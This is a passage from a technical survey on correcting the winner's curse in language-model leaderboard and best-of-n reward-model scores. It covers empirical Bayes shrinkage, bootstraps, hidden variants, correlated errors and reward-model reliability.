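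To check the method on real results, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and computed the adjustment on one half, then compared the winner's score with its score on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error of the top score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than the adjustments in the table partly because each score is based on half as many tasks.

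The correction worked better on some benchmarks than others. It cut the error in the winner's score from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench Instruction Following. On Tau2 Airline, it turned an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59. It made the error larger only on Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench test, where the winner had a clear lead and its score needed almost no correction.

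All these figures include only the inflation that comes from chance in which tasks a test uses. They leave out other sources, such as training on the test tasks or developers reporting only their best model variants.

### Four corrections compared

Held-out scores are noisy themselves, so Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every model's true success rate. They fitted a model to the SWE-bench Verified results in which the chance of success depends on a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

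chance that model j solves task i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(abilityⱼ + easinessᵢ))).

The fit used the 472 tasks that some models solved and others didn't. The simulation used this fit to generate 100 artificial leaderboards, each with 173 models and 472 tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores on a leaderboard together, as it would in reality. Four corrections were applied to the same winners.

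One of the four was empirical Bayes with a beta prior. A beta distribution describes proportions between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues fitted its two parameters, a and b, to the scores of all 173 models. A model that solves x of N tasks then has a posterior mean of (x + a)/(N + a + b). The root mean squared error in the last column measures the typical size of the error for a single winner, including bias and random variation.

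| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Remaining bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes, beta prior | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the winner's bias, while the m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% and sample splitting removed nearly all of it. With only 100 leaderboards, each bias figure has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, so the bootstrap and sample splitting may both be unbiased, but empirical Bayes clearly leaves much of the bias in place.

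The methods differ less in their errors for individual winners. Compared with no correction, the mean squared error fell by 21% with empirical Bayes, 31% with sample splitting and 38% with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. About half of the uncorrected squared error is random variation around the average bias. Even subtracting that average bias of 1.41 points from every winner's score, which nobody could have known in advance, would have left a root mean squared error of about 1.4. Much of this variation is luck that all the models share, so comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

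Sample splitting had the least bias, but its squared error was larger than the m-out-of-N bootstrap's because its adjustment varied more between leaderboards (a standard deviation of 0.49 points, against 0.29). Further down the leaderboard, there was less bias to remove and the methods performed more alike. For second place, empirical Bayes and the m-out-of-N bootstrap both had a root mean squared error of 1.74.

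### Why shrinkage removed so little

Xu and colleagues caution that the result applies to this particular version of empirical Bayes, which assumes a beta prior and ignores the errors that models share. They don't explain why it corrected so little. The formula suggests a likely reason, though this is an inference and not one of their findings. The posterior mean can be rewritten as

N/(N + a + b) × score + (a + b)/(N + a + b) × prior mean.

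This is linear shrinkage, with a reliability of N/(N + a + b). Suppose the true success rates of the whole field average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. A beta prior with that mean and spread has a + b = 5.25. With 472 tasks, the reliability is 472/477.25, or 98.9%. Shrinkage therefore lowers a winning score of 79% by 1.1% of its 29-point lead over the average, or 0.32 points.

These parameters are round numbers, not the fitted ones, but any prior for such a wide field gives a similar result. Because the test is very good at telling strong models from weak ones, an estimator with this prior barely shrinks any score. But the winner's curse arises from choosing among the few best models, which are much harder to tell apart.

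Now suppose the ten best models form a group of their own. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors that differ between models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reliability within this group is 4/(4 + 2.25), or 64%. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best of the ten is about 1.54 × 2.5, or 3.85, points above the group's average. Luck accounts for 36% of this lead, which makes the winner's curse 1.4 points, more than four times the correction from the wide prior.

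The wide prior is wrong about the top of the field. With the illustrative parameters, it implies that about 8% of models, or 14 of 173, have a true success rate above 79%. If those models existed, the top score would probably be well above 79%. In fact no model scores higher than that, and several score just below it. A prior that puts many models above a certain score gives little reason to think that a model with that score was lucky.

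Ignoring the shared errors is unlikely to be the cause, because it should make shrinkage too strong. Errors that all models share raise or lower their scores together, so they don't add to the spread between models. An analyst who subtracts the full error variance from the variance of the scores therefore underestimates how much the models truly differ.

Andrews and colleagues had a similar problem with a normal prior in their study of neighborhoods, because the true values were not quite normally distributed. Empirical Bayes reduced the winner's curse without eliminating it. In simulations based on those data, its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region, and tended to do worse where the normal prior fitted worse.

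### What a better prior could change

A more flexible prior could fit the sharp fall in the density of scores near the top, but it would have to estimate the slope from only about a dozen scores. By Tweedie's formula, with errors of 1.5 points, a correction of 1.4 points requires the density there to halve about every 1.1 points.

Fitting the prior only to the leading models would also increase shrinkage, but the winner's score would then shrink toward a value that is too high. That value is the group's average, which would be inflated because models chosen for their high scores have already had better luck than average.

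It may be safer to use information other than the scores. For example, the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified both run Claude 4.5 Opus, but in different agent software. An analyst could predict each entry's score from its underlying model and shrink the score toward that prediction. The prior should then be much narrower than one based on the whole field. Xu and colleagues tested none of these alternatives, so their simulation doesn't show how well empirical Bayes could do with a better prior.

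### Where empirical Bayes works well

Shrinkage toward a prediction has worked well for a different problem, that of estimating a model's accuracy on a topic when a large test has too few questions on it to measure this directly, perhaps only ten. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compared three estimates: the model's own score on the topic, a regression prediction based on other topics and models, and an empirical Bayes average of the two.

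They tested four small open models on a range of question-answering datasets. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset and compared the estimates from each sample with the accuracy on the full dataset. Averaged over topics, the mean squared error of empirical Bayes was about 30% lower than that of the topic scores and 20% lower than that of the regression. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, and for most datasets they contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

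Shrinkage makes a larger correction when there are so few questions. If a model answers 60% of the questions on a topic correctly, ten questions give a standard error of about 15 points. Suppose true accuracy typically differs from the prediction by 10 points. Reliability is then 29%, so the estimate depends mostly on the prediction. With 500 questions, reliability would be 95%. Shrinkage gained little on BIG-bench, where most topics have many questions. For the BIG-bench tasks in which models write out their answers, the plain scores had a lower squared error than empirical Bayes (0.0010 against 0.0016).

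Fogliato and colleagues measured the average error over all topics and didn't single out the topic or model with the best score, so their 30% figure doesn't show how much of a winner's inflation the method would remove. In the SWE-bench simulation, empirical Bayes lowered the winner's mean squared error by 21% but left 78% of its bias.

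## When candidates are hidden or make the same errors

The corrections described so far use every candidate's score. But on a public leaderboard, an analyst may see only the candidates that scored best in developers' private tests. Even when all the scores are public, candidates often fail on the same items, so a hundred of them may inflate the top score no more than a handful of independent candidates would.

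### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues call this count conservative because it covers only the main leaderboard. Another 16 on the image leaderboard bring the total to 43.

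Outsiders can't calculate how much luck contributed to the published score, because the private scores are still secret. To estimate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is between 10 and 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

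### Why published winners make a bad prior

If a developer picks a variant by the same score it publishes, an analyst who knows the prior can estimate the variant's true safety without knowing how many candidates there were. But empirical Bayes would estimate that prior from the losing scores, which are hidden.

Other developers' published scores may be a poor substitute for the missing candidates' scores, because they may also have been selected as the best of several. In the earlier group of models, true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and test errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose many developers each draw ten variants from this group and publish the best score. The published scores then average 77.7%, while the true accuracies of the published models average only 72.8%. The published scores have a variance of only 8.6, because the best of ten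 varies less than a single score. Subtracting the error variance of 16 gives a negative number, so the analyst would conclude that all the models are equally good and estimate 77.7% for each, which is still 4.9 points too high on average.

Any linear shrinkage toward the average of the published scores has this problem, because it doesn't change that average and so doesn't change the average inflation.

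Tweedie's formula fails as well. If a single variant's score has density f and cumulative distribution F, the best of k independent scores has the density k × F^(k−1) × f. The slope of its logarithm is

slope of log f + (k − 1) × f/F.

The extra term is positive, so applying the formula to published winners gives estimates that are too high by σ²(k − 1)f/F. In the example, a published score of 80% becomes 75.2% instead of the correct 73.6%. A published score of 75% becomes 80.1% instead of 71.8%, so the formula reverses the order of the two models.

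Knowing the number of tries, k, would fix this. If F is the distribution of a single score, the best of k scores has distribution F^k, and taking the k-th root recovers F. Without k, the same published scores could come from a few tries in a strong group or many tries in a weaker one. An analyst who uses no prior and assumes that all variants are equally good also needs k, because the best score is inflated by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three variants and 2.0 with 27.

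Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, for example three. Publishing the losing scores would give analysts the number of variants tried and data for estimating a prior.

### Errors that candidates share

On Chatbot Arena each variant gets its own questions and voters, so the variants' sampling errors are largely independent. On most benchmarks all models answer the same items, and their errors are correlated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, split the error of a score into three parts:

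error = part common to all models + part common to one family + individual part.

A test that happens to contain many hard items lowers every model's score. Models trained from the same base model also tend to fail on the same items, so each family has its own shared error. The rest of a model's error is specific to that model.

Only differences between candidates affect which one wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the expected gain from selection unchanged. When a developer chooses among variants of one family, selection therefore inflates the winner's score only through the errors specific to each variant, but when the candidates come from different families, the errors shared within each family also contribute.

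For n equally good candidates whose normal errors all correlate at ρ, the winner's curse is

M × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where M is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Ten models that each fail on 2% of prompts show a lowest rate of about 1.0% if each answers its own 500 prompts. If all ten answer the same 500 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the lowest rate is about 1.3%.

Using the same items for everyone is therefore a good way to compare candidates. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tested eight configurations of one language model with 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When all eight configurations answered all 64 questions, the top score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration got eight questions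 of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. The comparison favors shared items because each configuration gave eight times as many answers in the shared design, which by itself makes the standard error 2.8 times smaller.

They also proved an upper limit on the winner's curse that holds for independent errors with any distribution. For n candidates, the limit is √((n − 1)/(2n)) times the square root of the sum of the error variances. For ten equally noisy candidates, the limit is 2.12 standard errors, compared with 1.54 for normal errors. An analyst can use the limit without a prior, but still has to know how many candidates there were.

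### Why shrinkage cannot find a common error

An error that all candidates share cancels when we compare their scores, but it remains in the winner's own score. If the test items are unusually easy, that score is too high by the full amount of the shared error, which we can't detect from the spread of the scores.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the posterior mean when K candidates share part of their error. Let x̄ be the average score, μ the prior mean and τ² the variance of true values, and let v and c be the variances of the individual and the common error. Then

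posterior mean = μ + τ²/(τ² + v) × (x − x̄) + τ²/(τ² + v + Kc) × (x̄ − μ).

The middle term shrinks the candidate's lead over the group, using only the individual error. The last term determines what share of the group's distance from μ is real. This share falls toward zero as K grows, because individual luck and real differences average out over many candidates, but the common error does not.

Suppose ten models average 72% on a test, one of them scores 80%, and earlier tests of similar models put the prior mean at 70%. True accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error variance of 16 is split equally between the individual and common parts. The formula keeps 53% of the top model's 8-point lead over the group but only 9% of the group's 2-point lead over the prior mean, because most of the group's lead is probably due to an easy test. The resulting estimate of the top model's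 true accuracy is 74.4%.

Empirical Bayes normally estimates μ from the same scores. Here that gives μ = 72%, so the last term is zero and the estimate is 76.2%. This estimate still contains the common error of about 1.8 points, and adding more models to the same test would not remove it. To correct for it, the analyst needs a prior mean from another source. The same is true of a measurement bias that affects all models equally, such as one that arises because they all recognize the test and behave better on it.

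Hu and Tang tested the part of the correction that needs no outside information. They studied systems that rewrite their own instructions, test several rewrites and keep the best. Each rewrite's measured gain is its score minus the score of the current version on the same items. If the current version scored too low by chance on those items, all the gains are too high. The error specific to each rewrite, as opposed to this shared error, made up roughly half of the error variance (44–60%).

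They shrank each winner's lead over the other rewrites in its round, using a reliability estimated from the results on single items. With 16 test items, the leads were on average 5.0 points too high before the correction and within 0.6 points of the right value afterwards. This is good evidence that shrinkage works when the analyst sees all the candidates and separates the two kinds of error. But the reliability estimate from a single run was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

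### How many independent tries 27 variants amount to

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* noted in 2014 that several corrections for selection assume independent estimates, which is unrealistic for data such as gene activity. Yang and Chen address this problem for variants that nobody outside the company can see. They start from the submitted model's lead over a fixed competitor, which an outsider knows, and ask how many variants the developer could have tried before that lead stops being good evidence that any of them is better than the competitor.

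In the worst case for the test, every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. All the leads then share one error, G, which combines the family's error with the competitor's, and each lead also has an individual error with standard deviation s. For a given G, the chance that one lead stays below m is Φ((m − G)/s), and the chance that all k do is the k-th power of this. So

chance that the best lead exceeds m = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/s)^k].

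Yang and Chen assume a minimum correlation between the variants and find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%. They repeat the calculation for every possible correlation to get a sensitivity curve. If the curve gives k = 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is significant for up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tried.

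The table shows the results for 27 variants when the variants and the competitor correlate at 0.5. The last column is calculated for equally good variants, using the formula for the winner's curse with correlated errors.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries | Average inflation, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent leads | 2.90 | 27 | 2.00 |
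| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 1.52 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 1.08 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 0.75 |

A single model would need a lead of only 1.64. For the significance threshold, 27 variants are thus equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on the correlation. The effective number of candidates depends on the quantity being calculated, and these figures are too high for the average inflation. At a correlation of 0.56, the significance threshold corresponds to 14 independent tries, but the average inflation of 1.33 standard errors corresponds to only about seven.

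The calculation has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average. A family of many near-copies and one very different model has a high average correlation, but the different model still adds a separate chance of a lucky score.

### One family, two correlations

The correlation depends heavily on how the analyst computes it. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1,319 math problems from GSM8K. When they pooled all the items, the variants' results correlated at 0.90. But leaderboards of this kind rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and the variants' errors in that average correlated at only 0.46.

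The difference arises because pooling weights every item equally, so MMLU dominates, while averaging the two scores weights each benchmark equally. GSM8K has far more sampling error because it has fewer items. It contributes 91% of the error variance in the average, with a correlation of 0.40 between variants, while MMLU contributes 9%, with a correlation of 0.94. Weighting the two correlations by these shares gives about 0.45. For 27 equally good variants, a correlation of 0.46 implies an average inflation of 1.47 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.90 implies 0.63.

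Even the correlation of 0.46 assumes that another version of the test would contain new questions on the same subjects. If the 57 subjects of MMLU could also have been different, the correlation between the variants is much higher, at 0.92. An analyst has to decide which kind of repeat test matters before computing the correlation, and can't compute it at all for a hidden family.

### Leads that were never significant

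Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of 394 claims that a model is better than the next-ranked model from another developer, 391 had no statistical support even before correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbors on a crowded leaderboard will inevitably have close scores, so these results are a reason to distrust exact ranks but not evidence that hidden selection is common.

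Hidden variants can affect whether the few clear leads are significant. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. With 27 variants, that lead is significant only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the calculation's other inputs. In the public families that Yang and Chen scored on the leaderboard's own average, the lowest correlation in each family was at most 0.79. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every correction.

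The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that developers on this leaderboard tried as many. The method also assumes a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains new ones in response to the benchmark results. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they had and when they fixed the set.

### A hundred prompts that behave like three

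Hidden selection also happens when a developer tries many prompts on a single model and reports only the best result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured how much this inflates the reported score on three text classification tasks with two small models. The inflation reached 8.8 percentage points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 test items.

The prompts' errors were strongly correlated. The study estimated the effective number of candidates both from the correlation pattern of the results and from the inflation itself. By either estimate, 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. For prompts written by a language model, the effective number was only 2–4% of the actual number, compared with 14–24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Asking a model for many more prompts may therefore add little variety.

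The study then compared six ways of reporting the winner's score, including no correction, cross-fitting and a bootstrap. Two of the corrections subtract an upper limit on the expected largest error. The one that used the actual number of prompts subtracted so much that it did worse than no correction. The one that used the effective number had the lowest mean squared error or tied for the lowest. Correlation may not explain all of the excess, because an upper limit is too large even for independent candidates.

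The effective number also can't replace n in the table for independent normal errors. On 100 items the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points, so an inflation of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. It would take about 16 equally good independent candidates to produce that much inflation, far more than the effective number of 3.5. The estimate seems useful only with the formula that the study pairs it with.

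### Reporting a score after automatic tuning

Developers increasingly use programs called tuners to search for a good prompt. A tuner tests candidates, rewrites the best ones and tests again on the same items. The formulas for a single choice no longer apply, because later candidates are built from earlier ones that scored well partly by luck. In Hu and Tang's experiments, reusing 16 items for 11 to 20 rounds inflated the current version's score by 13.6 points more than the starting version's. The difference was 7.2 points with 64 items and 1.7 with 256. Scoring both versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

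Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol for this situation called SIREN:

1. Stop the tuner and freeze its shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of items that the tuner never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and give it a weight proportional to exp(score/T). A small T concentrates the weight on the top candidate.
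4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half, using these weights.
5. Repeat this with ten random splits and average the results.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items many times. Each item affects both the weights and the held-out scores, and the calculation accounts for both without running the tuner again.

They tested SIREN on math and law questions with eleven open models and two tuners. Their reference was the score that the same weighting rule gives over 100,000 random splits. The top candidate's raw score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference, depending on the subject and tuner, while SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

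Most of that gap reflects real differences between candidates rather than winner's curse. SIREN estimates the performance of a developer who picks a candidate at random with the given weights. The experiments used T = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scored 10 points higher got only about 11% more weight. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is below the true performance of a good candidate. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the performance of its own selection rule on new data, the raw top score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24.

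A developer who deploys the top candidate would need a much smaller T to get a relevant estimate. But SIREN's confidence intervals rely on weights that change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, intervals for a rule that always picks the top one contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7–96.0% for the smooth weights. The guarantee also covers only the shortlist the tuner produced, not what another run of the same tuner would find.

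## Discounting the reward score of the output chosen from many

Best-of-n scores are in some ways easier to correct than leaderboard scores. The developer sees all n scores, and the outputs share a prior because they are independent draws from one language model answering one prompt. But the size of the scoring error is harder to estimate, because a reward model gives each output one fixed score, so there is no number of test items to calculate the error from.

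For any one output, the reward model's mistake is measurement bias. But the mistakes differ between outputs, so across a large group they act like random errors. Shrinkage can correct for them if the analyst has an outside estimate of their size.

### The discount under a normal model

Suppose quality varies between outputs to the same prompt with standard deviation τ, and the reward model adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, both normal. Linear shrinkage then keeps a share r = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each output's lead over the average. The best of n outputs leads by M√(τ² + σ²) in score on average, where M is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. So

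expected true lead of the winner = r × M × √(τ² + σ²) = √r × M × τ.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, the best of 100 outputs scores about 2.5 above average, but its true quality is only about 1.5 above average. The difference of about 1.0 is the winner's curse. If the chosen output scored exactly 2.5 above average, the standard deviation of its true quality is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so its true quality is probably between 0.5 and 2.5 above average.

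The last form of the equation shows how much the reward model's errors reduce the gain. A perfect reward model would pick the truly best output, whose lead averages M × τ, so an imperfect one achieves a fraction √r of the possible gain. With a reliability of 0.6, the score exaggerates the winner's lead by two thirds, but choosing by it still achieves 77% of the possible gain.

### The same winner with a lower forecast

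If all outputs have the same prior and the same reliability, shrinkage multiplies the gap between any two scores by the same positive number. The order stays the same, so users get the output they would have got without the correction, and regret doesn't change. The discount matters for decisions that depend on the size of the score.

One such decision is whether an output is good enough to use. Suppose a developer returns the top-scoring output only if its quality is at least 2 above average, and otherwise passes the prompt to a person. An output with a raw score of 2.5 appears to qualify, but its expected quality is 1.5, and the chance that its true quality reaches 2 is only about 15%. An output needs a score of 3.3 for an expected quality of 2, and 4.7 for a 95% chance that its true quality is at least 2. Only about one output in 700,000 scores that high, so a developer who wants this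 much certainty needs a better reward model rather than more samples.

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of outputs to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect this training, so the scores can't show whether all the outputs to that prompt fall below a safety threshold. The discount applies to the winner's lead over the average output for that prompt, and the average quality has to be estimated from another source.

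The discount also affects how many outputs are worth drawing. Going from 100 to 1,000 outputs raises the chosen output's expected score by 0.73 but its expected quality by only 0.44. If the extra 900 outputs are worth drawing only when they raise expected quality by more than 0.6, a developer who mistakes the raw score for quality will draw them, and shrinking the scores prevents this error.

With a fixed reliability, further sampling always improves quality at least slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the reward model's training data set a limit. They assume normally distributed quality and a reward model trained on m comparisons between pairs of responses, where a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

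true gain ≤ τ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pm))).

K measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the language model usually produces. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The second term in the minimum appears because m comparisons cover at most 2m responses, and no method can do better than finding the best relevant one among them.

If pm is 300, the second term is 6.4. K reaches that value at about 1,600 outputs, after which the limit on the true gain stops rising. Raising the limit by 10% would take nearly four times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and smaller ones trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in true gain. This result supports the general pattern, but it doesn't give a stopping point for a particular reward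 model, because nobody can measure p directly.

### When shrinkage picks a different output

Discounting can change the order of the outputs if some scores are noisier than others, as with the infection rates in El Salvador. Suppose one output scores 2.5 above the average with a reliability of 0.4, and another scores 1.8 above it with a reliability of 0.7. Their expected true leads over the average are 1.0 and 1.26, so the second output is the better choice. The first would have to score more than 3.15 above the average to overtake it.

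If both outputs come from the same prior, these reliabilities mean that the error variance is 3.5 times as large for the first output. That could happen if the first output is in a language or format that was rare in the reward model's training data. Noise also differs when scores are averages of different numbers of measurements. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a prompt-search system, shrinks each candidate's measured gain according to that gain's standard error. In that system, the noise is larger than the spread of true effects, so the correction removes more than half of a typical lead.

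A difference in prior means can also change which output has the highest expected quality. Suppose a developer draws outputs from two language models, and the average quality is 0 for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one. If the reward score has a reliability of 0.6 for both, an output from the weaker model that scores 2.0 has an expected quality of 0.6 × 2.0, or 1.20. An output from the stronger model that scores 1.7 has an expected quality of 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.22.

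Prior means also matter in Hu and Tang's study of systems that rewrite their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of the proposals were real improvements, so the prior mean μ of a rewrite's true gain is negative. If s is the standard deviation of true gains and e that of independent measurement errors, the expected true gain is positive only when

measured gain > −μ × e²/s².

If rewrites are 2 points worse on average, and the standard deviation is 3 points for true gains and 4 points for errors, a rewrite has to score at least 3.6 points better than the current version to be kept. This rule is the best for a single decision if the prior is right. In Hu and Tang's experiments, however, it did no better over whole runs than keeping every rewrite that scored higher. They suggest this may be because, when the loop reuses its test items, the current version's own lucky score already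 makes it harder to replace.

### Estimating the reliability of a reward model

The normal discount appeared early in research on reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derive the factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, using a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They call this factor the degree of overoptimization, although a higher value means less of the score is error.

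They also connect it to accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, which is how often it prefers the better of two outputs. They solve the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π.

The table shows what this implies for the winner.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the winner's lead that is real (r) | Share of the possible gain achieved (√r) |
|---|---|---|
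| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

When a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, almost two thirds of its top-scoring output's lead is error. This conversion from accuracy to reliability only works for random pairs of outputs to the same prompt. If a benchmark pairs good outputs with obviously bad ones, both accuracy and the estimated reliability are too high. Mistakes in the human labels make both too low.

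Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model chooses outputs. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true standard, and used the others to choose the best of n outputs, with n up to 1,280. More accurate models generally achieved more of the possible gain (a rank correlation of 0.75). But among pairs of models with similar accuracy, true quality held steady for some as n grew and clearly fell for others, which can't happen under the normal model.

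An analyst can estimate the discount more directly by asking people to rate a sample of outputs and regressing the ratings on the reward scores, comparing each output only with others for the same prompt. The slope is the discount, in rating points per unit of score. Random noise in the ratings makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, 500 ratings with a noise variance of 1 would give a standard error of about 0.05.

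Repeated ratings of the same output show how much raters disagree, but they can't reveal a preference that all raters share. If people favor long or confident answers, the regression counts that preference as quality. A random sample also contains few outputs like the winner. Only about three in 500 score more than 2.5 above average, so the analyst should add some high-scoring outputs. Choosing them by score doesn't bias the slope if the relationship is linear.

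Some tasks have trusted labels, such as the results of an automatic checker for math answers. For other tasks, Gao and colleagues introduced a "gold" reward model that takes the place of human judgment and also labels the training data for smaller reward models. An analyst can then score every output with the gold model and a smaller one, and see how much of the winner's lead under the smaller model remains under the gold model.

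This doesn't require new samples for each n. With N outputs sorted from the lowest to the highest reward score, the output in position i wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The average gold score of the winner is therefore

Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold score of output i.

If both scores use the same units, dividing the winner's lead in gold score by its lead in reward score gives the fraction of the reward lead to keep at each n. Under the normal model, this fraction is the same for every n. If it falls as n grows, that suggests the normal model discounts the highest reward scores too little, as can happen when errors have heavy tails. The comparison can't show where the gold model itself disagrees with people.

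The method that takes the fewest resources is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as error, but this misses any errors they share. Suppose that, of the error variance of 0.4 in the earlier example, 0.3 is shared by all the models and 0.1 is specific to each. Their disagreement reflects only the 0.1, so the analyst would estimate a reliability of 0.9 and a true lead of 2.25 for the winner instead of 1.5. Models trained on the same preference data may well share most of their errors.

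### Shrinking the calibration of each rater

Raters also use rating scales differently. One person's 60 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a separate line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward score + offset + noise.

When a rater has given few ratings, the estimate of this line is poor, so Raj shrinks each rater's slope and offset toward the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is the usual reliability. This adjustment doesn't change the reward model.

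Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, using 1,394 raters who each gave 6 to 144 ratings. On held-out ratings, one line for all raters had a typical error of 25.52 points out of 100. Separate lines without shrinkage lowered the error by 7.02%, to 23.73, and shrunken lines lowered it by 8.58%, to 23.33, so most of the improvement came from treating raters separately. Shrinking only the offsets and using the common slope lowered the error by 7.46%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the offsets.

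Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the common line. Shrunken lines beat the common line with five or more ratings per rater but were worse with about three. The method also raised the error for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether it hurts people with unusual views. It doesn't work with every reward model. On coherence ratings, it lowered the error by 42% with one base model but more than doubled it with two others.

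PEBS doesn't change which output best-of-n sampling picks for a single rater. Raj proves that the corrected scores keep the outputs in the same order if the rater's slope is positive. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and accuracy on pairs was identical with and without shrinkage. PEBS could still change whether an output passes a threshold, such as one a developer sets on predicted harm ratings. On a separate dataset, it lowered the error in predicted harm ratings by 9.66%. Raj didn't measure how much PEBS reduces the winner's curse, and PEBS wouldn't remove an error that inflates an output's score for every rater.

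### Reward models with a variance for each output

To discount outputs by different amounts, a developer needs an error estimate for each output. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) derive these estimates from uncertainty in the reward model's weights. They train the model as usual, then treat some of its weights as normally distributed around their trained values. The distribution is wide for weights that the training data barely constrain. Because the weights are uncertain, each output's score has a mean and a variance, and the variance should be larger for outputs unlike the training data.

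The mean is the original score. If the model's assumptions were right, that score would already be the posterior mean, because the prior on the weights shrank it during training. The output with the highest score would then be the best choice on average, whatever its variance. Shrinking the score again with the new variance would partly count the prior twice.

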